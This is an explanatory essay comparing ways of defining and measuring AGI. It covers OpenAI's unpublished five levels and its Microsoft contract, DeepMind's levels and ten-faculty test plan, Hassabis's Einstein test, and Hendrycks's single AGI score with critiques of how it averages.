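The change at Level 2 is larger. In July the standard was a person with a doctorate solving "basic" problems without tools, although basic problems rarely need a doctorate. In September it was an hour of work by a trained expert. A bookkeeper might take that long to reconcile a small firm's monthly accounts, using software and without needing a doctorate. A system that solves short logic puzzles very well but can't reconcile the accounts could therefore be a Reasoner under the July definition and only Level 1 under the September definition.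 The September definition is easier to test because an evaluator can time experts on a set of tasks and then give the system the same tasks, but it doesn't specify which tasks count or how many the system has to finish.

The drafters deliberately gave no single definition of AGI because they considered the term too vague and too binary. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, made a similar criticism when he resigned in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he called AGI "an overloaded phrase" that encourages either-or thinking. He added that his team had been "fleshing out" the levels and that he hoped he and OpenAI would publish a related paper soon. This was probably the paper that WIRED saw, or a later draft of it.

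### Why it stayed unpublished

Some of WIRED's sources said that OpenAI's negotiations with Microsoft had been an obstacle to publishing the paper, while another said that the paper fell short of the company's technical standards. OpenAI denied that it had held the ideas back to protect the partnership, and said that the levels were an early attempt at terminology, not a scientific paper.

The case for the Microsoft explanation is that publishing the scale would have weakened OpenAI's bargaining position. In late 2024 OpenAI's board could still declare AGI, and Microsoft's access to later technology depended on whether it did. The contract defined AGI loosely, which gave the board considerable discretion that specific public claims about what AI can do at each stage would have reduced.

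If OpenAI had published the paper and its board had declared AGI a year later because a system could work alone for several days, Microsoft's lawyers would have pointed out that this was Level 3 and that OpenAI's own researchers had described two further levels. If a system had instead done the work of a whole organization and the board had said nothing, perhaps to keep Microsoft's money coming, anyone with an interest in a declaration could have quoted the description of Level 5 and asked what was missing.

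Leaving AGI undefined would have softened this, since no level was officially the threshold. But it would have been awkward for OpenAI to publish a paper calling AGI too vague and too binary to define while its board claimed the right to decide, yes or no, whether the company had reached AGI.

But publishing the paper could also have helped. When Elon Musk asked a court in 2024 to rule that GPT-4 was already AGI, a paper that put such models on the lowest of five levels would have been useful evidence for OpenAI. The expert panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on in October 2025 had no public criteria, and a finished version of the scale might have supplied them.

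There is firmer evidence that OpenAI worried about how its public statements might affect the contract. In February 2025 Altman published *Three Observations*, an essay on the economics of AI. In a footnote to the term AGI, he wrote that he did "not intend to alter or interpret the definitions and processes" that governed the relationship with Microsoft. He called the footnote silly but said he added it because journalists might otherwise write something silly. But if a passing use of the term in a blog post needed a disclaimer, a research paper about stages of general AI would have needed a more careful one.

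This evidence doesn't prove that Microsoft was the reason OpenAI did not publish the paper. WIRED's sources were anonymous, and the two explanations are compatible, because a company has little incentive to polish a paper that could weaken its negotiating position. Brundage's account is consistent with either explanation. He left partly because limits on what he could publish had "become too much", but he attributed them to OpenAI's high profile and did not mention Microsoft. He also thought some limits were reasonable and had helped to write them. OpenAI's leaders could also be sensitive about research for other reasons. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman had rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticized the company.

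A more mundane explanation is that nobody was left in charge of the paper, a common reason for unfinished papers to be abandoned. When Brundage left, OpenAI split the AGI Readiness team among other groups, and he was still arranging to transfer some projects to a colleague.

### What OpenAI's leaders told outsiders

On 26 September 2023 Altman joked that "AGI has been achieved internally" on r/singularity, a Reddit forum for speculation about runaway machine intelligence. He soon edited the post to say he was "just memeing" and that a real announcement would not come in a Reddit comment, according to Cuthbertson (2023), in *ChatGPT boss says he’s created human-level AI, then says he’s ‘just memeing’*. Hours before the post, OpenAI had unveiled a version of ChatGPT that could process images and sound. Nobody outside OpenAI could check the claim, which is partly why it caused such a stir. Ten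 months later, executives presented the levels to staff and said OpenAI was on the first.

In October 2023 Altman said that people would have taken ChatGPT for an AGI ten years earlier, The Decoder reported. That may well be true, and it helps explain why he came to distrust the term, since people tend to reserve "AGI" for whatever machines cannot do yet.

He applied this to the levels in an interview that Bloomberg published on 5 January 2025. He said that AGI had "become a very sloppy term" and that, for each of the five levels, one could find people who would call it AGI. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* quotes him explaining that the levels were meant to give "more specific grounding" on progress than a yes-or-no question could. This is the clearest public statement of the scale's purpose, and it matches Brundage's reasoning.

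In the same interview, though, Altman predicted that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's term as president, which ends in January 2029. Time also cited a blog post from the same days in which he was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. The prediction is hard to assess after what he had just said about the levels, because AGI could mean anything from Level 1, which had already been reached, to Level 5, which would require a machine able to do the work of a company within four years. Keegan (2025), in *Altman*, wrote that Altman had admitted to moving the goalposts.

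On 20 January 2025, amid rumours of a secret breakthrough, Altman told his followers on X that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*). This is consistent with his blog post, since one can know how to build something without having built it. But investors who read the post and enthusiasts who read the denial could easily have come away with different ideas of how close OpenAI was.

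Not everyone at OpenAI agreed with him. After the company released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, one technical employee said publicly that OpenAI had already achieved AGI and that o1 made this "even more clear". Windows Central's *We have already achieved AGI. It's even more clear with O1* quotes the employee's reason, that the company's AI was "better at most tasks than humans". This is close to the charter's definition, but it omits the words about autonomy and economic value, which make that definition demanding.

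During 2025 the company's leaders moved from calling the term AGI sloppy to treating its definition as unimportant. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* collects several of their statements. In a March blog post, OpenAI wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive at a distinct moment but now saw it as one step in a gradual series of increasingly useful systems. In August, Altman said that AGI was "not a super useful term". That autumn, he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would rather define that goal when the time came than "satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI".

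In December Altman went further on the Big Technology Podcast. He said that the industry had "got it wrong with AGI, we never defined that", and suggested that AGI might already have arrived, Windows Central reported. OpenAI did have a definition, in its charter and in its largest contract, so he presumably meant that nobody had agreed on one precise enough to identify AGI.

These remarks have a good argument behind them. If systems improve gradually, any single threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a description of what each system can do is more informative than a label. The five levels were an attempt at such a description. The Decoder's objection concerns OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. The deal, signed in October 2025 between Altman's August and December remarks, still made the exact moment matter, because a declaration of AGI would change Microsoft's rights and OpenAI's payments.

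### Whether OpenAI still uses the levels

OpenAI gave no public sign of using the levels in 2026, though it has not announced that it dropped them and may still use them privately. The contractual reason for caution ended in April 2026, when payments to OpenAI's main partner stopped depending on AGI, but the company still did not release the paper. When Greg Brockman spoke of an "AGI era" that September, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

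OpenAI now publishes other measures. In September 2026 it reported how much AI was speeding up the company's research. One figure was the median researcher's daily use of coding agents, which had passed $600 at customer prices by mid-August. On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested a statistic called perplexity as the shared measure and called it their "closest approximation of model IQ".

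Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next in a passage probabilities of *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*), and lower is better. A model that gave the right words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as a model that always spread its probability evenly over four words, including the right one.

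Perplexity is easier to compare precisely than the five levels, but harder to relate to human work. Two laboratories that test their models on the same text and count words in the same way can compare results to several decimal places, though they could still disagree about whether a system does "the work of an organization". But a fall in perplexity from 4 to 3.6 doesn't show whether a model can now keep a firm's accounts, or how it compares with the person who keeps them. Using perplexity to set limits relative to people would require a way to translate it into human performance. Altman and Brockman propose to base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what the models do, but Constantin notes that they did not specify where it should lie or who would check.

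## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI and its test plan based on human cognition

Google DeepMind published its scale of progress towards AGI, whereas OpenAI did not publish the full version of its scale. In November 2023 eight DeepMind researchers set out levels that rank AI systems against people. One of them was Shane Legg, who had proposed the name AGI for Goertzel's book. In March 2026 another DeepMind team that included Legg proposed testing systems against people, one mental ability at a time.

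### The 2023 levels

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper better known as "Levels of AGI", compared nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them:

1. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so AGI need not be conscious or think as people do.
2. Both generality and performance count.
3. AGI need not do physical work, but it does need metacognition, such as the ability to learn new tasks or to know when to ask for help.
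4. It is enough to show that a system could do the work, even if laws or customs stop anyone from using it.
5. Test tasks should resemble things people value in real life, even when they are hard to score.
6. A definition should describe stages, as engineers do for self-driving cars, and not a single finish line.

The resulting grid has six levels of performance, each with a narrow and a general version.

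| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small tasks online |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
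| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

From Level 2 up, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. To be rated at a given level, a general system must reach it on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so Morris and colleagues rated them "Emerging AGI" overall.

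"Levels of AGI" does not always strictly follow its rule of comparing systems with skilled adults. It rates DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because the system makes better pictures than most people can draw. But most people can't draw well, and DALL-E 2 might have been rated a level or two lower if compared with illustrators.

The levels also help compare other definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues thought "Competent AGI" best matched many of them, but they placed the definition in OpenAI's charter at "Virtuoso AGI", two levels higher. By their reading, a system could count as AGI to most researchers well before it met OpenAI's definition.

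Autonomy has a separate scale, which runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels practical, but people still choose how much to delegate. A hospital might use a system that diagnoses better than 90 per cent of doctors only as a consultant, for second opinions. That would not lower the system's rating on the main grid. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", so it is less clear whether such a system would qualify under that definition.

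Morris and colleagues offered no test for placing a system on the grid. They left open which tasks to include, what share a system must pass and whether any task should be compulsory. They expected the share to be very high but below 100 per cent, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. Aguilera Briones credits the framework with making it harder to change the criteria for AGI once systems meet them, because a dispute about one level doesn't affect the others. But he points out that it has no set procedure for revising the levels, and that the choice of benchmarks and the certification of results remain tied to DeepMind.

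### Ten faculties and a three-stage test

The 2026 framework from Burnell and colleagues divides cognition into ten faculties, based on research in psychology and neuroscience. Eight are basic, while problem solving and social cognition each combine several others. The last column of the table shows results for an invented system, which the example below explains.

| Faculty | What it covers | Percentage of adults the invented system outscores |
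|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text | 38 |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | 91 |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | 55 |
| Learning | Acquiring new knowledge and skills | 24 |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information | 97 |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | 88 |
| Metacognition | Knowing and monitoring one's own thinking | 31 |
| Executive functions | Planning, inhibition and mental flexibility | 46 |
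| Problem solving | Finding solutions to problems in particular domains | 85 |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social information and responding well | 72 |

An appendix breaks these abilities down much further. Memory includes remembering to do something later, such as buying milk on reaching the shop, and forgetting outdated information that would get in the way. Social cognition includes negotiation and deception. On learning, Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or within a single context. They think AI systems should be able to keep acquiring knowledge over time and retain it.

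In the first stage, evaluators give a system many tasks for each faculty. Each task should target a specific ability, and the set should vary in difficulty and format, since a system may do well only because a certain kind of question suits it. The tasks should be kept private so that the system cannot have been trained on the answers. An independent third party should audit the tasks and the results.

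In the second stage, evaluators give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. In the third, they calculate the percentage of those people the system outscores on each faculty and plot the ten results as a cognitive profile.

Suppose evaluators test the invented system's executive functions with three tasks. It scores 80 on planning a delivery route, 76 on suppressing a habitual answer and 36 on switching between two sorting rules, for an average of 64. If 460 of 1,000 adults who do the same tasks average less than 64, the system is at the 46th percentile. The evaluators then repeat this for the other nine faculties.

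The system falls below the median in perception, learning, metacognition and executive functions, although its average percentile of 63 suggests human-level ability. An assistant with this profile might know a company's rules better than most of the staff and still fail to pick up a new procedure that a colleague shows it. The profile also leaves out some of the unevenness, because the score for executive functions averages two decent results and a poor one.

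Each percentile is also uncertain. With 1,000 people in the sample, chance differences in who took part give the 46th percentile a margin of error of about 3 points either way. With 100 people the margin is about 10 points, so the system might well be above the median. Burnell and colleagues list other sources of uncertainty, including badly designed tasks, tasks that measure the wrong ability and the tendency of AI systems to answer the same question differently each time.

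### The three example profiles

Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method with three hypothetical systems. The first falls below the human median in at least one of the ten faculties, and they expect it to struggle in at least some real situations. The second is above the median in all ten, and they expect it to do well in many situations. The third reaches the 99th percentile in all ten.

Google DeepMind describes a system that scores above the median in every faculty as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but not of all the faculties together, because someone who is worse than the system at memory may be better at attention. A system exactly at the median in all ten faculties would outperform few people in every one of them, just as few people are above the median in ten abilities at once.

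The claim for the strongest system is better supported. Burnell and colleagues say that it can match almost anyone in the sample on all ten faculties. At most 1 per cent of people beat it on any one faculty, so it equals or outscores at least 90 per cent of the sample on all ten, however the abilities are related. Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability.

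### A profile instead of a pass mark

Burnell and colleagues do not specify which profile would count as AGI. They regard the framework as a starting point, and nobody yet knows enough to set a pass mark. For example, deciding whether the 40th percentile in attention is good enough would require knowing how much weak attention harms a system's work, and they acknowledge that researchers have yet to establish such links. Developers can also see from a profile what to fix, which is harder with the single AGI score that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025.

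A profile of ten separate results also shows degrees of generality, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, found missing from the 2023 grid. It at least distinguishes a system that beats the median person in three faculties from one that does so in nine.

The disadvantage of a profile is that it can't settle a dispute over whether a system is AGI. If OpenAI and Microsoft had used this framework in their contract, they would still have had to agree on a threshold. DeepMind could also publish a strong profile without having to say whether it had built AGI.

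### Adults in general or professionals

DeepMind's 2023 levels compare a system with people who have the relevant skill, while its 2026 framework compares it with educated adults in general. The difference matters most for specialist knowledge, which the framework puts under memory. If 1 per cent of the sample are lawyers, a system could know more law than 97 per cent of the sample but less than every lawyer in it. It would score very high in the profile but be unfit to give legal advice.

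Current systems would not necessarily look weak against a baseline of professionals. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) found in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that between 2023 and 2026 leading systems passed expert baselines on a growing set of well-specified tasks, including graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and structured medical diagnosis. But their abilities remained uneven, so switching to a professional baseline would probably lower some parts of a system's profile much more than others.

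An evaluator can also recruit professionals to set a standard for a job, such as tax accountants for tax returns, but it is not obvious who the professionals are in a faculty such as attention or memory. Adults in general are therefore a sensible choice for comparing minds, while someone deciding whether to replace an accountant needs a comparison with accountants.

### Whole systems and real work

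Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, partly because the components may be hard to separate. They point out that the human brain also consists of interconnected modules. Giving the people in the baseline the same tools makes the comparison fair, but tools can also change which ability a test measures, so evaluators have to decide on tool use for each task.

Google DeepMind's researchers also say that cognitive tests can help explain why a system fails but cannot replace tests on the work it will actually do, such as benchmarks of paid work. A company that wants to use AI to handle insurance claims still has to test it on them, because ten good scores don't guarantee that the system can combine its abilities over a long task with missing documents and an angry customer. The framework also leaves out a system's propensities, such as its willingness to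 take risks, so it wouldn't show that an assistant able to check payments rarely does so.

### The contest for missing tests

When DeepMind published the framework, good tests did not exist for half of the faculties. On 17 March 2026 Burnell and colleagues announced a contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, to design tests for the faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants had until 16 April. The prizes totalled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries for each faculty and $25,000 for each of the four best entries overall.

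Turn Bench won a prize for executive functions in a DeepMind hackathon. One of its two creators describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* as a set of simple games whose conditions change partway through. In one, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that produces them. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, spent five days of game time on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It recognized the mistake, wrote "I must finish what I started", and kept building.

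Even Turn Bench, a winning entry, fell far short of what the framework requires. Five people tried its creature-battling games and found them trivial, which suggests that the models' failures are real weaknesses. But with five people, percentiles can only be measured in steps of 20, and five acquaintances would not be a representative sample of adults. The creator also doubted that scores would carry over to real work. Decades of research link people's test results to professional success, but there is little comparable evidence for language models.

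*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entry on executive functions, which tested models on scheduling employees' shifts. Conventional software can calculate the best possible schedule, so each answer gets a score from 0 to 100 without a human judge. The models planned worse as the problems grew from 105 slots to 3,360. Their average score fell from 81.5 on small problems to 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones, and the score of the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 100 to 53.8. These spring 2026 results compare models with a perfect schedule, not with people. A human manager without software might also do badly with 3,360 slots, and a cognitive profile would need to include that person's score.

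As of early December 2026, DeepMind does not appear to have published a full ten-faculty profile of any current model. The closest substitute is *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, which estimated eight clusters of ability and found that two Gemini 3 models had the highest overall capability. Its estimates come from a statistical model of performance on a test battery and do not give the percentage of people a system outscores.

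DeepMind published a narrower test on 24 November. Five of its creators had also worked on the cognitive framework. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts that most people should find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The top five of the 18 models tested were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on single attempts, but averaged only 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently over repeated attempts and close variants of the same question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

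Such unreliability matters for a profile because a system's percentile could depend on whether evaluators count its average attempt or its worst one. But the exam doesn't show how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only seed questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wanted failures that would look absurd. *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced a second contest to find more such questions. It runs for three weeks with $50,000 in prizes, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026).

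### Hassabis's Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, defines AGI as human-level cognition, with the full range of human cognitive abilities. This is close to the idea behind the ten faculties, but he has also proposed a much harder test. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, October 2026) describes it as training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, down from his estimate of three to five years earlier in 2026.

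Accounts of the test differ. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes a test with a 1901 cut-off in which the system must produce Einstein's 1905 results, including special relativity and E = mc². The cut-off date changes what the system has to invent. In 1907, Einstein published a central idea of general relativity, that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. A system with a 1911 cut-off could read about both this idea and special relativity, neither of which would be available with a 1901 cut-off.

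Almost nobody could pass the Einstein test, whereas half of the people in DeepMind's baseline are above the median in any given faculty. Passing one test would not imply passing the other, since a system could beat the median adult in all ten faculties without ever producing a new theory of physics, or derive relativity but be very bad at reading facial expressions. The Einstein test mainly concerns abductive reasoning (finding the best explanation for some observations) and knowledge discovery. Burnell and colleagues include both in their framework but do not treat creativity as a faculty, partly because people disagree about how to judge it.

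The Einstein test meets the requirement for held-out questions, because a system cannot have memorized a theory that nobody had written down. But no current commercial model can take it, since they have all been trained on text about relativity. Someone would have to train a new model on old texts, and if it failed, the cause might be the small amount of surviving text. Spektrum's *Grenzen des maschinellen Entdeckens* reports that researchers have begun to study whether models trained only on historical knowledge can retrace great discoveries. Such tests also need rules about hints and repeated attempts, because a physicist who picks the right theory out of 10,000 attempts, or who asks the model to reconcile gravity with special relativity, has done part of the work.

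Zahavy (2026), a DeepMind researcher, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models cannot pass such a test. Zahavy thinks a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly work out their consequences but could not come up with the assumptions itself. Einstein had too little data to infer them from patterns, and premises cannot be deduced, so he needed an imaginative jump that Zahavy believes language models are structurally unable to make.

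Events since January have supported the first half of this argument more clearly than the second. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that, within ten days in November 2026, AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity. The proof shows how far machine deduction has come. The work on gravity is closer to what Hassabis has in mind, but VentureBeat adds that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies, and the jump may have occurred in those steps.

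## A single AGI score built from human intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, divides the mind into ten abilities and combines them into a single score, on which 100 per cent means AGI. Google DeepMind's profile of ten faculties, published five months later, has no pass mark. Hendrycks's co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, and the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory of human intelligence on which the score is based.

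Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, meaning the breadth and depth of that person's abilities. The standard is what such people commonly know and can do, so a system doesn't have to master specialties such as surgery, tax law and Sanskrit. They reject the $100 billion profit test that OpenAI and Microsoft used, because a product such as the iPhone can generate billions without being intelligent. They also list dangerous kinds of AI that might arrive before AGI, including one that can design and produce a pandemic virus, so a low score doesn't mean a system is harmless.

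### Where the ten abilities come from

The score is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which combines the work of the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Researchers gave many people many tests and used factor analysis to find groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together. For example, people with large vocabularies tend to know more history, but vocabulary is a much weaker guide to how fast someone presses a button when a light comes on. The theory therefore puts vocabulary and history under one ability and reaction time under another.

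CHC theory has three layers. The bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as repeating a string of digits. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning and visual processing. McGrew's list has 16 of these, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). The top layer is general intelligence, or *g*, which reflects that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others. Almost all major intelligence tests that psychologists give in person now follow this scheme.

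Hendrycks and colleagues dropped abilities that depend on a body, such as smell and touch, and turned the rest into ten domains worth 10 per cent each. They combined processing speed and reaction speed into one domain and split long-term memory, a single ability in McGrew's list, into two, one for storing new memories and one for retrieving old ones.

### How the tests work

The framework describes tasks rather than setting a fixed exam, and a grader tries them on a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Each domain's points are divided among several parts. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, is worth ten points: four for induction, two for deduction, two for understanding what other people believe, one for planning, and one for adapting to a rule that changes without warning.

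For induction, Hendrycks and colleagues use Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test taker picks the shape that completes a pattern. They keep two sets of puzzles private and present each set in both pictures and words. In each format, a system gets no points below the 50th percentile of people, one point from the 50th and two from the 90th. A system at the 80th percentile in words and the 30th in pictures would get one point out of four.

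The standard varies from test to test. A system only has to match the average well-educated adult on speed. Full marks in science require the top grade in two subjects on US exams for advanced high-school students, which puts a system in roughly the top fifth of test-takers. Full marks in vision require generating short videos, which no human can do without tools.

A score of 100 per cent is well above the level of most humans, though Todd treats it as the human level in *Do we already have AGI?* Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that it represents someone who has mastered every tested dimension, not someone with a college degree. They published no total score for a person taking all the tests, so it is unclear how far below 100 a typical graduate would fall.

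### GPT-4 and GPT-5

The table gives the published scores, with an example of what each domain tests.

| Domain (10 points each) | Example task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition geometry problem | 4 | 10 |
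| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 or 5 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech over pub noise | 0 | 6 |
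| Speed | Pick the larger of two numbers at once | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 or 58 |

Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5's total as 58 per cent in their abstract and 57 in their discussion. The difference seems to come from working memory, where the four parts add up to 4 points but the summary table lists 5.

About a third of the improvement came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. Most of the rest came from reasoning, mathematics and language.

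Some of the low marks are not as bad as they look, because many parts of the test are all-or-nothing. GPT-5 got 0 out of 2 for visual reasoning, but a system earns those two points only if it scores above 80 per cent on each of five benchmarks. It also got 0 out of 4 for avoiding invented facts, which requires an error rate below 5 per cent on a set of short factual questions, so a model that invented answers 6 per cent of the time would get the same mark as one that did so constantly.

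### The missing memory

The zero for storing new long-term memories reflects a missing ability, not a strict threshold. A language model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, normally stay fixed after training. In use, the model can also draw on the text in its context window, which includes the current conversation. A new session starts with an empty window, so anything the user explained in an earlier session is lost unless other software puts it back.

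The tests check whether a system remembers what it learned in an earlier session. A grader tells the system something, gives it the equivalent of 48 hours of other experiences, and then asks about it in a new session with internet search and other external tools switched off. The system might have to name a fictional botanist's hobby, outline a 3,000-word story or encrypt a message with a cipher, all from memory. In another test, a user asks the system to always use the Oxford comma, and the grader checks a week later whether it still does so without a reminder.

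Hendrycks and colleagues consider memory storage perhaps the largest obstacle to AGI, and they call the usual workarounds "capability contortions". Some developers put everything relevant into a very long context window. This works for a set of program files but takes a lot of computation, and it fails when a task builds up weeks of material. Others use retrieval, in which software searches a database and adds relevant passages to the prompt. With a good database, a customer-service assistant can seem to remember a caller even though the model has no memory of them. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) points out that a score obtained this way measures the database rather than the model.

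Switching the tools off is still debatable. Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, and people who keep diaries aren't considered amnesic. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that looking up facts cannot replace the integrated memory that learning requires. This is convincing for skills, since a diary can remind a salesman of a client's birthday but won't make him better at handling clients. It is less convincing for the phone numbers and shopping lists in some of the storage tests. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a memory module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, but their rules don't specify whether a built-in file of notes would count as memory or as an external tool.

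### What an average hides

An arithmetic mean lets strength in one domain make up for a lack of ability in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) argues that averaging this way overstates how general GPT-5 is, because abilities depend on one another and the weakest part of a complex system limits the whole.

The geometric mean of *n* scores is the *n*th root of their product. It is lower than the arithmetic mean when the scores are uneven. For two domains with scores of 90 and 10, the arithmetic mean is 50 and the geometric mean is √(90 × 10) = 30. If both scores are 50, both means are 50.

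As percentages of full marks, GPT-5's domain scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 50, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, taking the higher figure for working memory as Fourati does. Their arithmetic mean is 58, and their geometric mean is 0 because one score is 0. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 because he replaces each zero with a floor of one millionth of full marks. The result depends heavily on the size of the floor. A floor of 1 per cent would give 39, although a system with 1 per cent of the required memory is hardly better off than one with none.

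Both means belong to a family with one adjustable number, *p*. For domain scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀,

*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. Instead of picking one value, Fourati averages over all of them from −1 to 1:

coherence score = ½ ∫₋₁¹ *M*(*p*) d*p*

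GPT-5 scores about 24 per cent on this measure and GPT-4 about 7. Fourati notes that these figures are close to the models' results on hard reasoning tests. A version of GPT-5 got about 18 per cent on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4 got about 6 per cent on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak evidence, because he uses a different benchmark for each model and scores on any benchmark depend on how hard its designers made it.

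The coherence score is also very sensitive to how one divides the mind into domains. The table shows how each of two changes affects GPT-5's results. The first, from Fourati, is a hypothetical successor that scores 30 on memory storage and is otherwise identical. The second merges the two memory domains into one, as in McGrew's list, and gives it a score of 20, the average of 0 and 40.

| Measure | GPT-5 as published | Memory storage raised to 30 | Memory domains merged |
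|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 58 | 61 | 62 |
| Geometric mean | 0 (16 with Fourati's floor) | 55 | 55 |
| Coherence score | 24 | 55 | 55 |

Merging the domains doesn't change what GPT-5 can do, but it more than doubles the coherence score because the zero is averaged with other scores in the larger domain. Fourati also tried geometric means inside the domains. GPT-5's reasoning score then fell from 70 to 19, largely because it scored zero on a card-sorting test worth one point in ten. If the domains were divided finely enough, almost any system or person would have a zero somewhere.

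Hendrycks and colleagues had anticipated the objection to averaging. They warned that a system with no memory storage could score 90 per cent overall and still be severely impaired, and they recommended publishing the ten domain scores as well as the total. Averaging can mislead people about how far a system is from AGI, but it doesn't affect whether the system meets their definition, which requires a score of 100. Each domain contributes at most 10 points, so a system reaches 100 only with full marks in all ten, and every kind of mean is then 100.

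### Why ten per cent each

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights because they want to reward breadth and do not know which abilities matter most in a machine. In people, reasoning tests strongly predict performance on other tests, but this may not be true of AI. They accept that other weights could be reasonable.

Reynolds replies that equal weighting is itself a strong claim. He argues that a slow system loses the same 10 points as one that retains nothing, even though the slow system can still learn and reason while the other can't build on experience. He would base the weights mainly on how closely each ability is associated with general intelligence in people. His example gives 14 per cent to reasoning, 13 each to knowledge and mathematics, 12 each to language and working memory, 8 each to vision and hearing, 7 to each of the two other memory domains and 6 to speed.

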